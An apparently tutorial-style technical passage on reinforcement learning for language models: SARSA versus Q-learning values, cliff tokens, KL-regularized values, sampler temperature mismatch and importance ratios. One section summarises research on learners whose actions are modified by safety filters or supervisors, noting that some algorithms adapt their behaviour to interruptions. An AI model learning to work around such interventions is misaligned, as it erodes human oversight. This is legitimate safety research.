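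GRPO's usual formula also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and in small groups this can reverse the result. Among groups of eight with four responses beginning with A and four with B, about two thirds contain no slip. In those groups, A responses earn 1 and B responses earn 0.7, so the standard deviation is only 0.15. After the division, each A response has an advantage of +1, for a total of +4. A group with one slip has a standard deviation of 1.93, and dividing by it shrinks A's total from −2.4 to −1.24. Averaged over all possible groups, A's total is −0.6 without the division and about +2.1 with it. GRPO still samples the slips and compares them with the policy's own average, but the division gives large, rare losses too little weight. In very large groups the standard deviation hardly varies, and A's total is negative again.

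### Slips in real models

Some tokens in ordinary mathematical responses make a correct answer much less likely. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the value of a partly written response as the share of the model's own continuations that reach the correct answer. They sampled 64 continuations after each token of responses from seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A *cliff token* is one that lowers the success rate by more than 0.1 plus a margin for sampling noise. In one response, Llama-3.1-8B began to factorize 1,092 correctly, then wrote a second 7 where it needed a 3, and most continuations from there failed.

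To test whether these tokens cause failures, Ko and colleagues took incorrect responses and had the model continue from just before or just after the first cliff token. With Llama-3.1-8B on a set of primary-school problems, 60 per cent of the continuations from before the token were correct, compared with 23 per cent of those from after it. But of the 358 responses that contained a cliff token, 32 per cent still reached the right answer. In one that did, the success rate dropped from 0.69 to 0.34 and later from 0.44 to 0.16, then recovered to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and corrected its arithmetic. An on-policy value includes these recoveries as well as the errors.

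Only some cliff tokens are exploratory outputs in the strict sense. In Llama-3.1-8B, tokens that were not the model's first choice and were drawn where it was uncertain made up about 5 per cent of all tokens but 53 per cent of the cliffs. In Qwen3-8B they made up 18 per cent of the cliffs. Nearly all the other cliffs were the token the model rated most probable, so always writing the most probable token would not remove them. In the two-token example, following that rule after A would give a reward of 1, the same value that Q-learning gives, because the right token is also the most probable one. In general the two values differ, because Q-learning uses the ending with the highest reward, whatever its probability under the model.

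The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft language model, describes a related search for tokens that sharply change the chance of success. Many of them lowered this particular model's chance without being mistakes, just as A is a sound opening for a model that makes no later mistakes. The developers turned such tokens into preference pairs, in which the preferred token raises the model's own success rate and the other lowers it. This trains the model to choose openings it can finish, which may not be the openings a better model would choose.

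### Learning to slip less

In cliff walking, the learner can't change a fixed $\varepsilon$, but a language model's slips are part of its policy. The update that makes A less likely also makes slips less likely, because $\partial J/\partial q = -6p$. Once $q$ falls below 0.05, A is worth more than 0.7 and becomes the better choice.

Suppose the two choices have separate parameters, the probability of A starts at 0.5, and training follows the exact gradient without a KL penalty. The probability of A falls to about 0.47 while the slip probability drops from 0.1 to 0.05. It then rises, and A's on-policy value approaches 1 as the slips disappear. This corresponds to SARSA with fading exploration, where the current policy's values converge to the best policy's, so SARSA's preference for the safe route would be temporary.

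Mistakes can be harder to remove when the model is confident in them. Ko and colleagues trained models on preference pairs that differ in a single token at a cliff. Accuracy improved more when the model had been unsure about the cliff token than when it had been nearly certain of it.

The KL penalty also limits how far the slips can disappear. A policy that never slips after A differs from the reference model, which slips one time in ten, and the objective charges for the difference. The value of A under the best policy for this objective has an exact formula. Suppose one token remains to be written after prefix $s$, and $Q(a)$ is the value of writing token $a$. The policy should maximize

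$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \beta \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}.$$

Define

$$Z = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

Solving the second definition for $Q(a)$ gives $Q(a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

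The divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\beta\log Z$ is the value of the prefix.

For longer responses, the same step applies from the last token backwards. Each token fully determines the next prefix, so the value of a token is the value of the prefix it creates, and

$$e^{V^*_\beta(s)/\beta} = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{V^*_\beta(s,a)/\beta},$$

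where $(s,a)$ is the prefix with $a$ appended. Applying this repeatedly until the response ends gives

$$V^*_\beta(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \mid s\right].$$

The expectation is over responses that begin with $s$ and that the reference model completes. For A it is

$$V^*_\beta(A) = \beta\log\left(0.9\,e^{1/\beta} + 0.1\,e^{-5/\beta}\right).$$

The last column of the table assumes that the reference model begins with A and B equally often.

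| $\beta$ | Value of A | Value of B | Slips after A under the best policy | Responses beginning with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approaching 0 | 1 | 0.7 | none | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.989 | 0.7 | almost none | 95% |
| 1 | 0.895 | 0.7 | 0.03% | 55% |
| 10 | 0.538 | 0.7 | 5.7% | 49.6% |
| growing without limit | 0.4 | 0.7 | 10% | 50% |

The better first token changes from A to B as $\beta$ rises past about 3.5. At $\beta = 10$, the best policy still makes enough mistakes after A to lower A's average reward to 0.66, and the KL penalty for reducing those mistakes subtracts another 0.12. B is then better, but the policy picks it only slightly more often than A, because the same penalty keeps the first token's probabilities close to the reference model's even split.

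The two ends of the table correspond to the two kinds of value from the tabular algorithms. When $\beta$ is small, the largest reward dominates the exponentials and the value approaches the maximum, as in Q-learning. When $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the value approaches the average reward of the reference model's completions. That average includes the effect of the reference model's errors, not those of the policy in training.

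Fox, Pakman and Tishby had derived the same kind of value for tabular problems in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015). Their algorithm, G-learning, penalizes departures from a simple prior policy, such as a uniformly random one, and relaxes the penalty as data accumulate. It begins by valuing the prior policy and gradually turns into Q-learning. Although G-learning is off-policy, it took a safer route during training on the cliff-walking problem, which people normally expect only of on-policy algorithms like SARSA. It did so because its target averages over the prior's random moves, including steps off the cliff.

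The formula also shows when a maximum is misleading for a language model. Suppose one ending of a prefix earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, with $\beta = 0.1$. If the reference model writes the good ending one time in twenty, the prefix is worth 0.70. If it writes that ending one time in a million, the prefix is worth 0.002, although the maximum is 1 in both cases.

$V^*_\beta$ describes the best policy, whereas PPO and GRPO updates use the current policy's behaviour throughout. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, where the KL penalty and its gradient are both zero, so in the two-token example the first exact-gradient update lowers the probability of A for any $\beta$. If $\beta$ is below 3.5, later updates raise it again as the slips become rarer. The current policy's value, including the KL penalty, equals $V^*_\beta$ only if training reaches the optimum.

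### Language models with learned action values

A model could also learn action values and use them to choose tokens, as Q-learning does. Yang and colleagues find that research on language models concentrates on policy gradients without a value network, and that value-based methods such as this, bootstrapping, and off-policy value networks remain largely unexplored.

*Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt, implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), built on the small model GPT-2. ILQL learns from a fixed collection of text with rewards and bootstraps from token to token. A true maximum over the vocabulary would include tokens that never appear in the data, whose values are guesses. ILQL instead fits $V(s)$ to the values of the tokens that do appear, and penalizes low estimates more heavily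 than high ones. In the two-token example, A would be worth 0.4 with equal penalties and 0.93 if the penalty for low estimates were nine times as large. To write text, ILQL adjusts the probabilities of a model trained to imitate the data, raising those of tokens whose value is above that of the prefix.

Snell and colleagues compared ILQL with a "single-step" method, which they note is called SARSA in other work. It learns the value of each token under the policy that produced the data, then favours the tokens with the highest values. In their illustration, which resembles the two-token example, most good film reviews begin "The movie was" and most bad ones begin "The movie wasn't". The single-step method picks "The movie was" because it is safer, even though the very best reviews begin "The movie wasn't".

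The maximum helped most where the data were a poor guide to the reward. In one dialogue task, a model had to ask questions that help to identify an image. The data were already close to optimal for the basic reward, and the scores of ILQL (−5.21) and the single-step method (−5.14) differed by less than the margin of error. A penalty for questions with uninformative answers made the data a poor guide, and ILQL then scored −6.57, the single-step method −7.63, and imitating the data −15.16. On Reddit comments with a reward of 10 for a positive vote count, ILQL scored 9.83 and the single-step method 6.23, but both had perfect scores on avoiding toxic comments.

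*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the KL-regularized value. It leaves the reference model unchanged and trains a smaller model to predict the rewards of the reference model's completions from any prefix. The formula for $V^*_\beta$ turns these predictions into token values, which reweight the reference model's probabilities. To collect training data, the guided model writes the beginning of a response and the reference model finishes it from a random point. The prefixes are therefore ones the guided model produces, while the completions come from the reference model, as the formula requires. The target for each prefix stays fixed during training and involves no bootstrapping, which is one of the three ingredients of the deadly triad.

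The main baseline, CD, guides the reference model by the average reward that model earns. Zhou and colleagues construct a case where this fails. One branch always gives a reward of 0.1. The other gives 1 with probability 0.05 under the reference model and 0 otherwise, so it averages only 0.05. For small $\beta$, CD therefore chooses the first branch and earns 0.1, while Q♯ chooses the second and learns to reach the reward of 1.

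The gap is smaller on real mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one sampled answer and the divergence from the reference model. GSM8K contains primary-school problems, and MATH contains competition problems.

| Reference model and task | Unguided | CD | Q♯ | Divergence, CD | Divergence, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 2.65 |
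| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Q♯ beat CD by 0.6 to 2.2 points, with less than half the divergence in all four cases. A one-billion-parameter value model also raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on MATH from 60.6 to 63.1 per cent.

Zhou and colleagues also tried a path-finding task in which pretraining teaches models to guess the first step. REINFORCE did no better than guessing, and DPO's accuracy fell to zero, while Q♯ and CD both scored nearly perfectly. Since CD did as well as Q♯, the gain came from learning token values and did not depend on the choice between an average and a soft maximum.

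A model can also learn from off-policy data without taking a maximum over actions. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to describe in words what will happen after an action if the current policy continues. The model learns by bootstrapping from a target description that combines the observed next state with its own prediction of what follows. Because the prediction concerns the current policy even when the data are old, the method is closer to Expected Sarsa than to Q-learning. The model then uses the resulting critique to revise its action, and the policy is trained to produce the revised action directly.

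An action here is a whole message or tool call rather than a single token. Hong and colleagues tested the method on competition mathematics, Twenty Questions and simulated customer service, and averaged the results over three runs. The results below are for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The replay version takes half of each training batch from older samples.

| Method | Mathematics, % correct | Twenty questions, % won | Retail service | Airline service |
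|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 73.4 | 24.0 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| GRPO | 71.8 | 25.6 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Natural Language Actor-Critic, fresh samples | 72.7 | 32.1 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Natural Language Actor-Critic, replay | 71.9 | 30.8 | 0.58 | 0.41 |

The method did better than PPO and GRPO in twenty questions and retail service, where the model acts many times. In mathematics the whole solution is one action, so the critic has no later action to predict, and PPO scored highest of the four. Replay roughly matched fresh sampling while needing half as many new responses, which supports reusing old data. On held-out retail conversations, however, the written critic predicted rewards less accurately than a numerical value model trained on the same data, explaining 33 per cent of the variation compared with 41 per cent. Hong and colleagues argue that the written critique is still more useful for improving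 the policy, because it contains reasons that the model can use to revise its action.

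## When the action taken differs from the one the policy chose

SARSA and Q-learning both assume that the action a policy chooses is the one that takes effect, but a safety filter may block a robot's move, a supervisor may steer a self-driving car back onto the road, or a damaged motor may fail to turn. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) worked out what several algorithms learn to do in such cases. The same analysis applies to language models, because most samplers do not draw tokens from exactly the probabilities the model computes.

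Langlois and Everitt add one element to the usual description of a reinforcement learning problem and call the result a *modified-action Markov decision process*. The new element is a selection rule, $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ takes effect in state $s$ when the learner's policy is $\pi$. They call $\pi$ the *virtual policy*. The actions that take effect follow the *empirical policy*:

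$$\dot\pi(a \mid s) = P_A(a \mid \pi, s).$$

In an ordinary problem the two policies are the same. Exploration noise is a simple case in which they differ. Suppose the policy always chooses the best-rated of $m$ actions, and a separate mechanism replaces that choice with a random action with probability $\varepsilon$. Then

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \frac{\varepsilon}{m}.$$

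The learner behaves exactly like an $\varepsilon$-greedy one, but the random moves come from the selection rule rather than the policy. Another kind of rule forbids some actions and divides their probability among the rest.

### What each learner accounts for

SARSA's target includes the value of the next action, which could mean either of two actions when there is a selection rule. *Virtual SARSA* draws a new action from the policy, whether or not that action takes effect. *Empirical SARSA* uses the action that did take effect.

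In the cliff-walking example, suppose the policy in cell B is to step right, but the noise mechanism substitutes a step down. Virtual SARSA draws "right" from the policy and updates the value of the previous step towards −6, as Q-learning does. Empirical SARSA uses "down" and updates that value towards −114. Over many visits, Empirical SARSA's target averages −8.8, which includes the risk of falling.

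Langlois and Everitt compare these three algorithms with direct reward maximization, in which the learner tries whole policies and keeps changes that raise the total reward. Evolution strategies work this way. They never estimate the value of individual actions, so the total reward reflects everything the selection rule does.

| Learner | Accounts for changes to later actions | Accounts for changes to the current action |
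|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | No |
| Virtual SARSA | No | No |
| Empirical SARSA | Yes | No |
| Direct reward maximization | Yes | Yes |

Q-learning and virtual SARSA both converge to the optimal action values for the environment without the selection rule. The proof requires every action to take effect in every state infinitely often, and virtual SARSA's policy must also become greedy over time. An $\varepsilon$-greedy policy does not guarantee the first condition, because the rule may block the same action every time.

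Empirical SARSA falls in between: it includes the rule's later effects in an action's value, but ranks the actions in the current state as if the chosen one were certain to take effect. This inconsistency can leave it with no stable policy. Langlois and Everitt give an example with three actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Action 1 is worth 2 and action 2 is worth −2. Action 3 gives a reward of 1 and returns the learner to the same state, but if the policy chooses action 3 with certainty, the rule carries out action 2 instead. While the policy always chooses action 1, action 3 is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the policy should switch to it. Once the policy always chooses action 3, it is worth 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so the policy should switch back. Mixing actions 1 and 3 does not help, because action 3 has the higher value whenever its probability is below 1.

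A one-step problem shows the harm in ignoring changes to the current action. Three actions earn 1, 0 and −1, and the selection rule picks each with probability proportional to $e^{-3\pi(a)}$, which favours actions that are unlikely under the policy. A learner that accounted for this rule would put most of its probability on the worst action.

| Learner | Policy's probabilities for the actions earning 1, 0 and −1 | Expected reward |
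|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual SARSA, empirical SARSA | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | −0.46 |
| Evolution strategy | 0.02, 0.33, 0.65 | 0.55 |
| REINFORCE | 0.51, 0.49, 0.00 | −0.54 |

Langlois and Everitt do not explain why REINFORCE did poorly, but its update rule shows why it need not maximize reward here. REINFORCE multiplies each reward by the gradient of $\log \pi(a)$, although the action came from $\dot\pi$. To follow the gradient of the expected reward, it would have to use $\log \dot\pi(a)$ instead. The same mismatch can occur in language-model training.

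*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) suggested that SARSA accounts for such changes because it is on-policy and that Q-learning ignores them because it is off-policy. Langlois and Everitt reject this explanation. They class virtual SARSA as on-policy, because it draws its next action from the current policy, yet it learns the same values as Q-learning. That classification is disputable, because virtual SARSA's sampling and target policies differ if the rule changes any action. But empirical SARSA and evolution strategies both learn from the behaviour they evaluate and still reach opposite answers in the three-action problem. Under either classification of virtual SARSA, the outcome can be predicted from the objective the algorithm satisfies in the long run, but not from whether it is on-policy.

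The result also depends on whether the designer treats an $\varepsilon$-greedy learner's random moves as part of its policy or as part of the selection rule. Virtual SARSA samples these moves and includes them in its values only if they are part of the policy. The robot's behaviour during training can be the same either way.

### Whisky-Gold

Leike and colleagues designed a small grid world called Whisky-Gold to test how learners treat an action that damages their later behaviour. A bottle of whisky stands on the learner's way to a goal. Moving over the bottle earns a small reward but makes most of the learner's later moves random.

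Langlois and Everitt trained each learner 15 times on a grid four cells wide and two high. After a learner takes a drink, a random move replaces its policy's choice 90 per cent of the time, and the random moves tend to lead away from the goal. A drunk learner whose policy is to go right moves right on only 19 per cent of steps and left on 36 per cent.

| Learner | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | Yes |
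| Virtual SARSA | Yes |
| Empirical SARSA | No |
| Evolution strategy | No |

Q-learning and virtual SARSA value the position after the drink as if the policy's later choices would all take effect. On that assumption, drinking the whisky adds reward with no downside. Empirical SARSA learns from the moves that actually follow, so the long delay in reaching the goal lowers the value it assigns to drinking.

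Q-learning and virtual SARSA would instead avoid the whisky if the training data recorded the move the policy chose rather than the move that took place. The stumbling would then look like a property of the world, in which choosing "right" while drunk often leads left, and both learners account for how the world responds to their choices. This works only if the selection rule depends on nothing about the policy except its probabilities in the current state.

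Avoiding such changes is not always desirable. In earlier work on supervisors who interrupt a learner, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) and Leike and colleagues found that SARSA adapts its behaviour to the interruptions while Q-learning does not.

### Temperature, top-p and top-k

A language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the sampler usually applies a selection rule that changes those probabilities before it draws a token. The virtual policy is the model's distribution at temperature 1, and the empirical policy is the distribution the sampler draws from.

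Dividing the model's scores by the temperature $\tau$ is the same as raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling:

$$\pi_\tau(v \mid s) = \frac{\pi(v \mid s)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_u \pi(u \mid s)^{1/\tau}}.$$

Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Both then rescale the probabilities of the kept tokens so they add up to 1.

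In the two-token example, a 0.1 chance of a slip after A made A worth 0.4, less than B's 0.7. The table shows how common sampler settings change that chance, assuming the sampler applies temperature before top-p.

| Sampler setting | Chance of a slip after A | Value of A | Better first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.5 | 0.19 | −0.13 | B |
| Temperature 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | B |
| Temperature 0.6 | 0.025 | 0.85 | A |
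| Temperature 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.93 | A |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.40 | B |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 0 | 1 | A |
| Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 | 0 | 1 | A |
| Top-k with k = 1 | 0 | 1 | A |

The better first token changes at a temperature of about 0.75, although the model is the same in every row. Top-p has an abrupt effect. A top-p of 0.95 keeps the slip, because the right token's probability of 0.9 is below the threshold, but lowering top-p to 0.9 removes it.

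REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO score the responses the sampler produced. If the sampler runs at temperature 1.5, PPO's value network learns a value of about −0.13 for the prefix A, and GRPO's group averages reflect the same figure. The rewards in these methods therefore always include the effect of the sampler settings, but the token probabilities the update adjusts may not.

### When the update uses different probabilities

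A policy-gradient update needs the gradient of $\log \pi_\tau$ to raise the expected reward at temperature $\tau$. To raise the expected reward at temperature 1 using samples from another temperature, it needs the gradient of $\log \pi$ and an importance ratio for each sample. An update that uses $\log \pi$ without the ratio does neither. Its reward reflects the effect of temperature on later tokens, but its gradient ignores the effect on the token being adjusted. Empirical SARSA has the same inconsistency.

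The resulting error has a simple form. At some prefix, let $q$ be the distribution the sampler uses and $\pi$ the model's full distribution at temperature 1. Let $Q(k)$ be the average reward after token $k$, let $V$ be the average over all tokens drawn from $q$, and let $b$ be the baseline. For the first update on a batch, the average change to token $k$'s score $z_k$ is proportional to

$$\sum_a q(a)\big(Q(a)-b\big)\big(\mathbf{1}[a=k]-\pi(k)\big) = q(k)\big(Q(k)-V\big) + (V-b)\big(q(k)-\pi(k)\big),$$

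where $\mathbf{1}[a=k]$ is 1 if $a$ is token $k$ and 0 otherwise. The term $q(k)(Q(k)-V)$ is what the correct update would produce, apart from a constant factor of $1/\tau$. The other term is the error. It moves the model towards the sampler's distribution after prefixes that do better than the baseline, and away from it after prefixes that do worse.

If every response earns a reward of 1 and there is no baseline, a correct update would on average change nothing, because the rewards favour no token. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens and gives one of them a probability of 0.1. At temperature 0.5 the sampler draws that token only 1.2 per cent of the time, and the error term lowers its score by 0.088 times the step size. At temperature 1.5 the error term raises the score by the same amount. Repeated updates make the error worse, because the sampler starts from the model's new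 probabilities each time. The model drifts towards always writing the same token at temperatures below 1, and towards choosing at random at temperatures above 1.

A baseline equal to $V$ removes the error, since $V - b$ is then zero. PPO's value network approximates $V$ at every prefix. GRPO instead uses the group's average reward at every prefix, which matches $V$ at the start of the response but not after the response has begun to go well or badly.

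Top-p and top-k produce the same error if the update computes probabilities over the full vocabulary. For a discarded token, $q(k)$ is zero and the error is $-(V-b)\,\pi(k)$. After a prefix whose value exceeds the baseline, the update makes every discarded token less likely, even though the sampler never picked any of them. In the two-token example with top-p 0.9, this happens to help because the discarded token is the slip. The update would also reduce the probability of a discarded token that led to a better ending.

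Reweighting can correct for temperature but not for discarded tokens. At temperature 0.5, each slip in the data would get a weight of 8.2, which brings A's estimated value back to 0.4. With top-p 0.9, the slip never appears in the data, so it can't be reweighted. The right token gets a weight of 0.9, and A's estimated value is 0.9 instead of 0.4.

### Experiments with training temperature

Two groups trained the same model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on reasoning tasks and reached different conclusions about temperature. In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted shorter solutions to mathematics problems. Their method samples eight responses per question, keeps those that are correct and no longer than 3,500 tokens, and trains the model to imitate them. In effect, this is REINFORCE with a reward of 1 or 0 and no baseline.

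Training was stable only at temperature 1. At 0.3 and 0.6, the responses became much too short and accuracy fell, sometimes to the point of collapse. At 1.2 and 1.5, the training loss kept rising and never converged. Zhao and colleagues attribute both failures to sampling from one distribution while updating another. The error term fits this pattern, since it is largest when there is no baseline. The loss measures how improbable the sampled text is under the model, so it should rise if a high temperature makes the model's distribution flatter.

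By the same argument, their recommended setting is not strictly on-policy either, because it combines temperature 1 with a top-p of 0.95, which discards up to 5 per cent of the probability at each token. Training with that setting still cut the average response from 10,178 to 2,186 tokens, while accuracy went from 59.0 to 59.9 per cent, so a small mismatch was evidently tolerable.

In *Scaling Up RL*, a report from NVIDIA, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) found that a temperature of 1.2 worked better than 0.6. Early in training, the run at 0.6 became unstable, and both its rewards and its score on a mathematics competition fell. The run at 1.2 started with lower rewards but overtook it. A second comparison late in training also favoured 1.2. They used a version of GRPO with a group baseline, limits on the size of each update and a small KL penalty. These features could all make a high temperature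 less harmful than it was for Zhao and colleagues, but the two recipes differ in too many ways to say which of them mattered.

Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage of a temperature of 1.2 to the variety of the responses. GRPO learns from differences between responses in a group, so it learns little when they are nearly identical. They also found that a high temperature delays the loss of variety during training but does not prevent it. They caution that the best temperature may depend on the model.

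*Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests the mismatch more directly. Its sampler uses a higher temperature where the model is uncertain about the next token and a lower one elsewhere. In one run, the update computed each token's probability at the temperature used to sample it, and in another, it used a single fixed temperature. The run with matching temperatures performed better and trained more steadily, especially early on. This is good evidence that the update should use the sampler's temperature, although it comes from a single comparison and from models with 1.5 billion parameters.

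When training remains stable, the choice of temperature has a modest effect. In *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 base models with GRPO at three fixed temperatures. They also tried a method that learns to choose a temperature between 0.6 and 1.5 as the model writes. It recomputes each token's probability at the temperature chosen for that token. The figures are average percentages of correct answers on six sets of mathematics problems.

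| Model | Before training | GRPO at 0.6 | GRPO at 1.0 | GRPO at 1.2 | Learned temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 13.2 | 27.7 | 28.9 | 29.4 | 30.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 22.4 | 37.6 | 38.5 | 39.6 | 40.9 |

Scores at the best and worst fixed temperatures differ by less than two points, while training added about 15. The learned temperatures were higher on harder problems and at words such as "assume" and "consider", and lower during calculations. In the two-token example, that would mean a higher temperature for the choice between A and B and a lower one for the token after A. Changing the temperature at every token did worse than letting the method keep the previous value. However, Zhou and colleagues tested each model with its own temperature strategy, so the table combines the effect of temperature on learning with its effect on the test.

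Training can work with very high sampling temperatures if some responses in each group are sampled at a lower one. In experiments by Zhuang and colleagues, training at a single temperature above 1.4 did not converge satisfactorily. But when they sampled some responses to each prompt at 1.0 and the rest at 1.8 to 2.1, the model did as well as with the best single temperature. With the rest at 2.8 to 3.1, accuracy still reached 0.51, compared with 0.56.

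*TGRL* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a higher temperature helps by sampling a mixed group of responses for each prompt, some at a low temperature and some at a high one, and subtracting the low-temperature average reward from the high-temperature average. In the two-token example with an even choice between A and B, the averages would be 0.81 at temperature 0.5 and 0.29 at 1.5, a difference of −0.53. Only the high-temperature responses produce updates, and the importance ratio uses the high temperature in both its numerator and its denominator. The method also gives more weight to tokens whose probabilities change most between the two temperatures.

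On six mathematics benchmarks, TGRL averaged 69.4 per cent with Qwen3-14B and 70.2 per cent with Qwen3-32B. The best competing method, a GRPO variant called DAPO, averaged 68.0 and 68.6 per cent. Lin and colleagues attribute part of this gain to the reward difference, but this is doubtful. The difference shifts the advantages of all the high-temperature responses to a prompt by the same amount, so it acts as a baseline. When the update uses the sampling temperature, such a baseline leaves the average update essentially unchanged. The gain more likely comes from the extra weight on temperature-sensitive tokens and the higher sampling temperature.

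### Training at one setting and deploying at another

Developers often train at a higher temperature than they use afterwards. Zhao and colleagues trained at 1.0 and tested at 0.6, Liu and colleagues trained at 1.2 and tested at 0.6, and Zhuang and colleagues trained at 1.0 or 1.2 and measured average accuracy at 0.2.

If the update uses the sampling temperature, the effect of changing the temperature after training depends on the ratio of the two temperatures. Going from 1.2 to 0.6 squares the odds between any two tokens, so a slip that the trained policy still made 10 per cent of the time would occur 1.2 per cent of the time. Going from 1.0 to 0.2 would reduce the same 10 per cent to about 0.002 per cent, and going from 0.6 to 1.2 would raise it to 25 per cent.

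Deploying a model at a higher temperature than it was trained at is therefore riskier than deploying it at a lower one. Suppose training has settled the first token but has not yet changed the chance of a slip. A model trained at 1.5 chooses B and earns 0.7 when deployed at 0.5, where A would have earned 0.93. A model trained at 0.5 chooses A and earns −0.13 when deployed at 1.5, where B would have earned 0.7. The model trained at the higher temperature is like a SARSA learner that keeps taking the long way round after its random moves have stopped. The other is like a learner that has settled on the path along the cliff edge before its random moves start.

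Sampling at a high temperature can also remove slips faster, because it produces more of them to learn from. When the update uses the same temperature as the sampling, a small increase in the gap between the right token's score and the slip's score raises A's value by 0.61 times that increase at temperature 1.5, 0.54 times at 1.0 and 0.14 times at 0.5. A model trained at a high temperature may therefore have fewer errors left when its developers lower the temperature.

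The results fit this account. Liu and colleagues trained one model at a temperature of 0.6 and another at 1.2, and monitored both at roughly the settings of their final tests (temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95). The model trained at 1.2 did better at these settings, even though the other model's training temperature matched the test temperature. Zhuang and colleagues trained with DAPO at temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2 and obtained average accuracies of 0.231 and 0.246, respectively, although 1.2 was further from the test temperature.

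Lowering the temperature does not remove every kind of error. The cliff tokens that Ko and colleagues described become more frequent wherever they are the most probable choice. A lower temperature also makes responses less varied, which matters when a user samples many answers and needs only one to be right.

A clean experiment would train models at several temperatures and test each model at all of them. The comparisons so far either keep the test temperature fixed or change the training and test temperatures together. They support training at 1.0 to 1.2 for later use at a lower temperature, at least for small models on problems with checkable answers, but they don't measure what happens when the temperature goes up after training.

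## Correcting for responses sampled from an older or slightly different model

Temperature and top-p change the sampling distribution by a known rule. Other differences between the sampling policy and the policy in training are harder to control. The sampler may run an older copy of the model, or the same model on different software, and the training batch then contains responses in the wrong proportions for the current policy.

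### The importance ratio

Let $q$ be the sampling policy, $\pi$ the target policy and $f(y)$ any quantity that depends on the response, such as its reward. Weighting each sampled response by $\pi(y)/q(y)$ gives the average under the target policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}\,f(y)\right] = \sum_y q(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}\,f(y) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[f(y)\right].$$

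The sampling probabilities cancel, provided that $q$ gives some probability to every response that $\pi$ can produce.

In the two-token example, suppose training has cut the slips after A from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, but the batch still comes from the older model. The ratio is 0.98/0.9 = 1.089 for the right token and 0.02/0.1 = 0.2 for the slip. The weighted average is

$$0.9 \times 1.089 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.2 \times (-5) = 0.88,$$

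which is A's value under the current policy. Without the ratio, the update would lower the probability of A, although A is now worth more than B's 0.7.

For a response of many tokens, the ratio is a product:

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} = \prod_t \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{q(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Products of this kind quickly become very large or very small. If the current policy gives every token of a 1,000-token response a probability 1 per cent higher than the sampler did, the ratio is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. If every token is 1 per cent less likely, the ratio is about 0.00004.

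The ratio averages exactly 1 over the sampler's responses, so differences between the two policies rarely all raise it or all lower it. But even differences in random directions can make a batch much less informative if they are large enough. Suppose each token's ratio is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal chance. Its square averages 1.01, so over 1,000 independent tokens the square of the response's ratio averages about 21,000. The *effective sample size*, as a fraction of the batch, is 1 divided by this average. A batch of 21,000 responses would then be about as informative as one response from the current policy. Random differences of 1 per cent would reduce the effective sample size by only about a tenth.

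Developers often limit or discard large ratios, which creates a bias against long responses. *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025), a guide to an open-source training library, gives the example of an average ratio of 1.1 per token. Over ten tokens, the ratios multiply to 2.6, which a typical limit would allow, but over 100 tokens they multiply to 13,780. The model then learns mostly from its short answers, even if the long ones are just as good. One remedy is to judge a response by the geometric mean of its token ratios, which is 1.1 at either length.

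### One ratio per token or one per response

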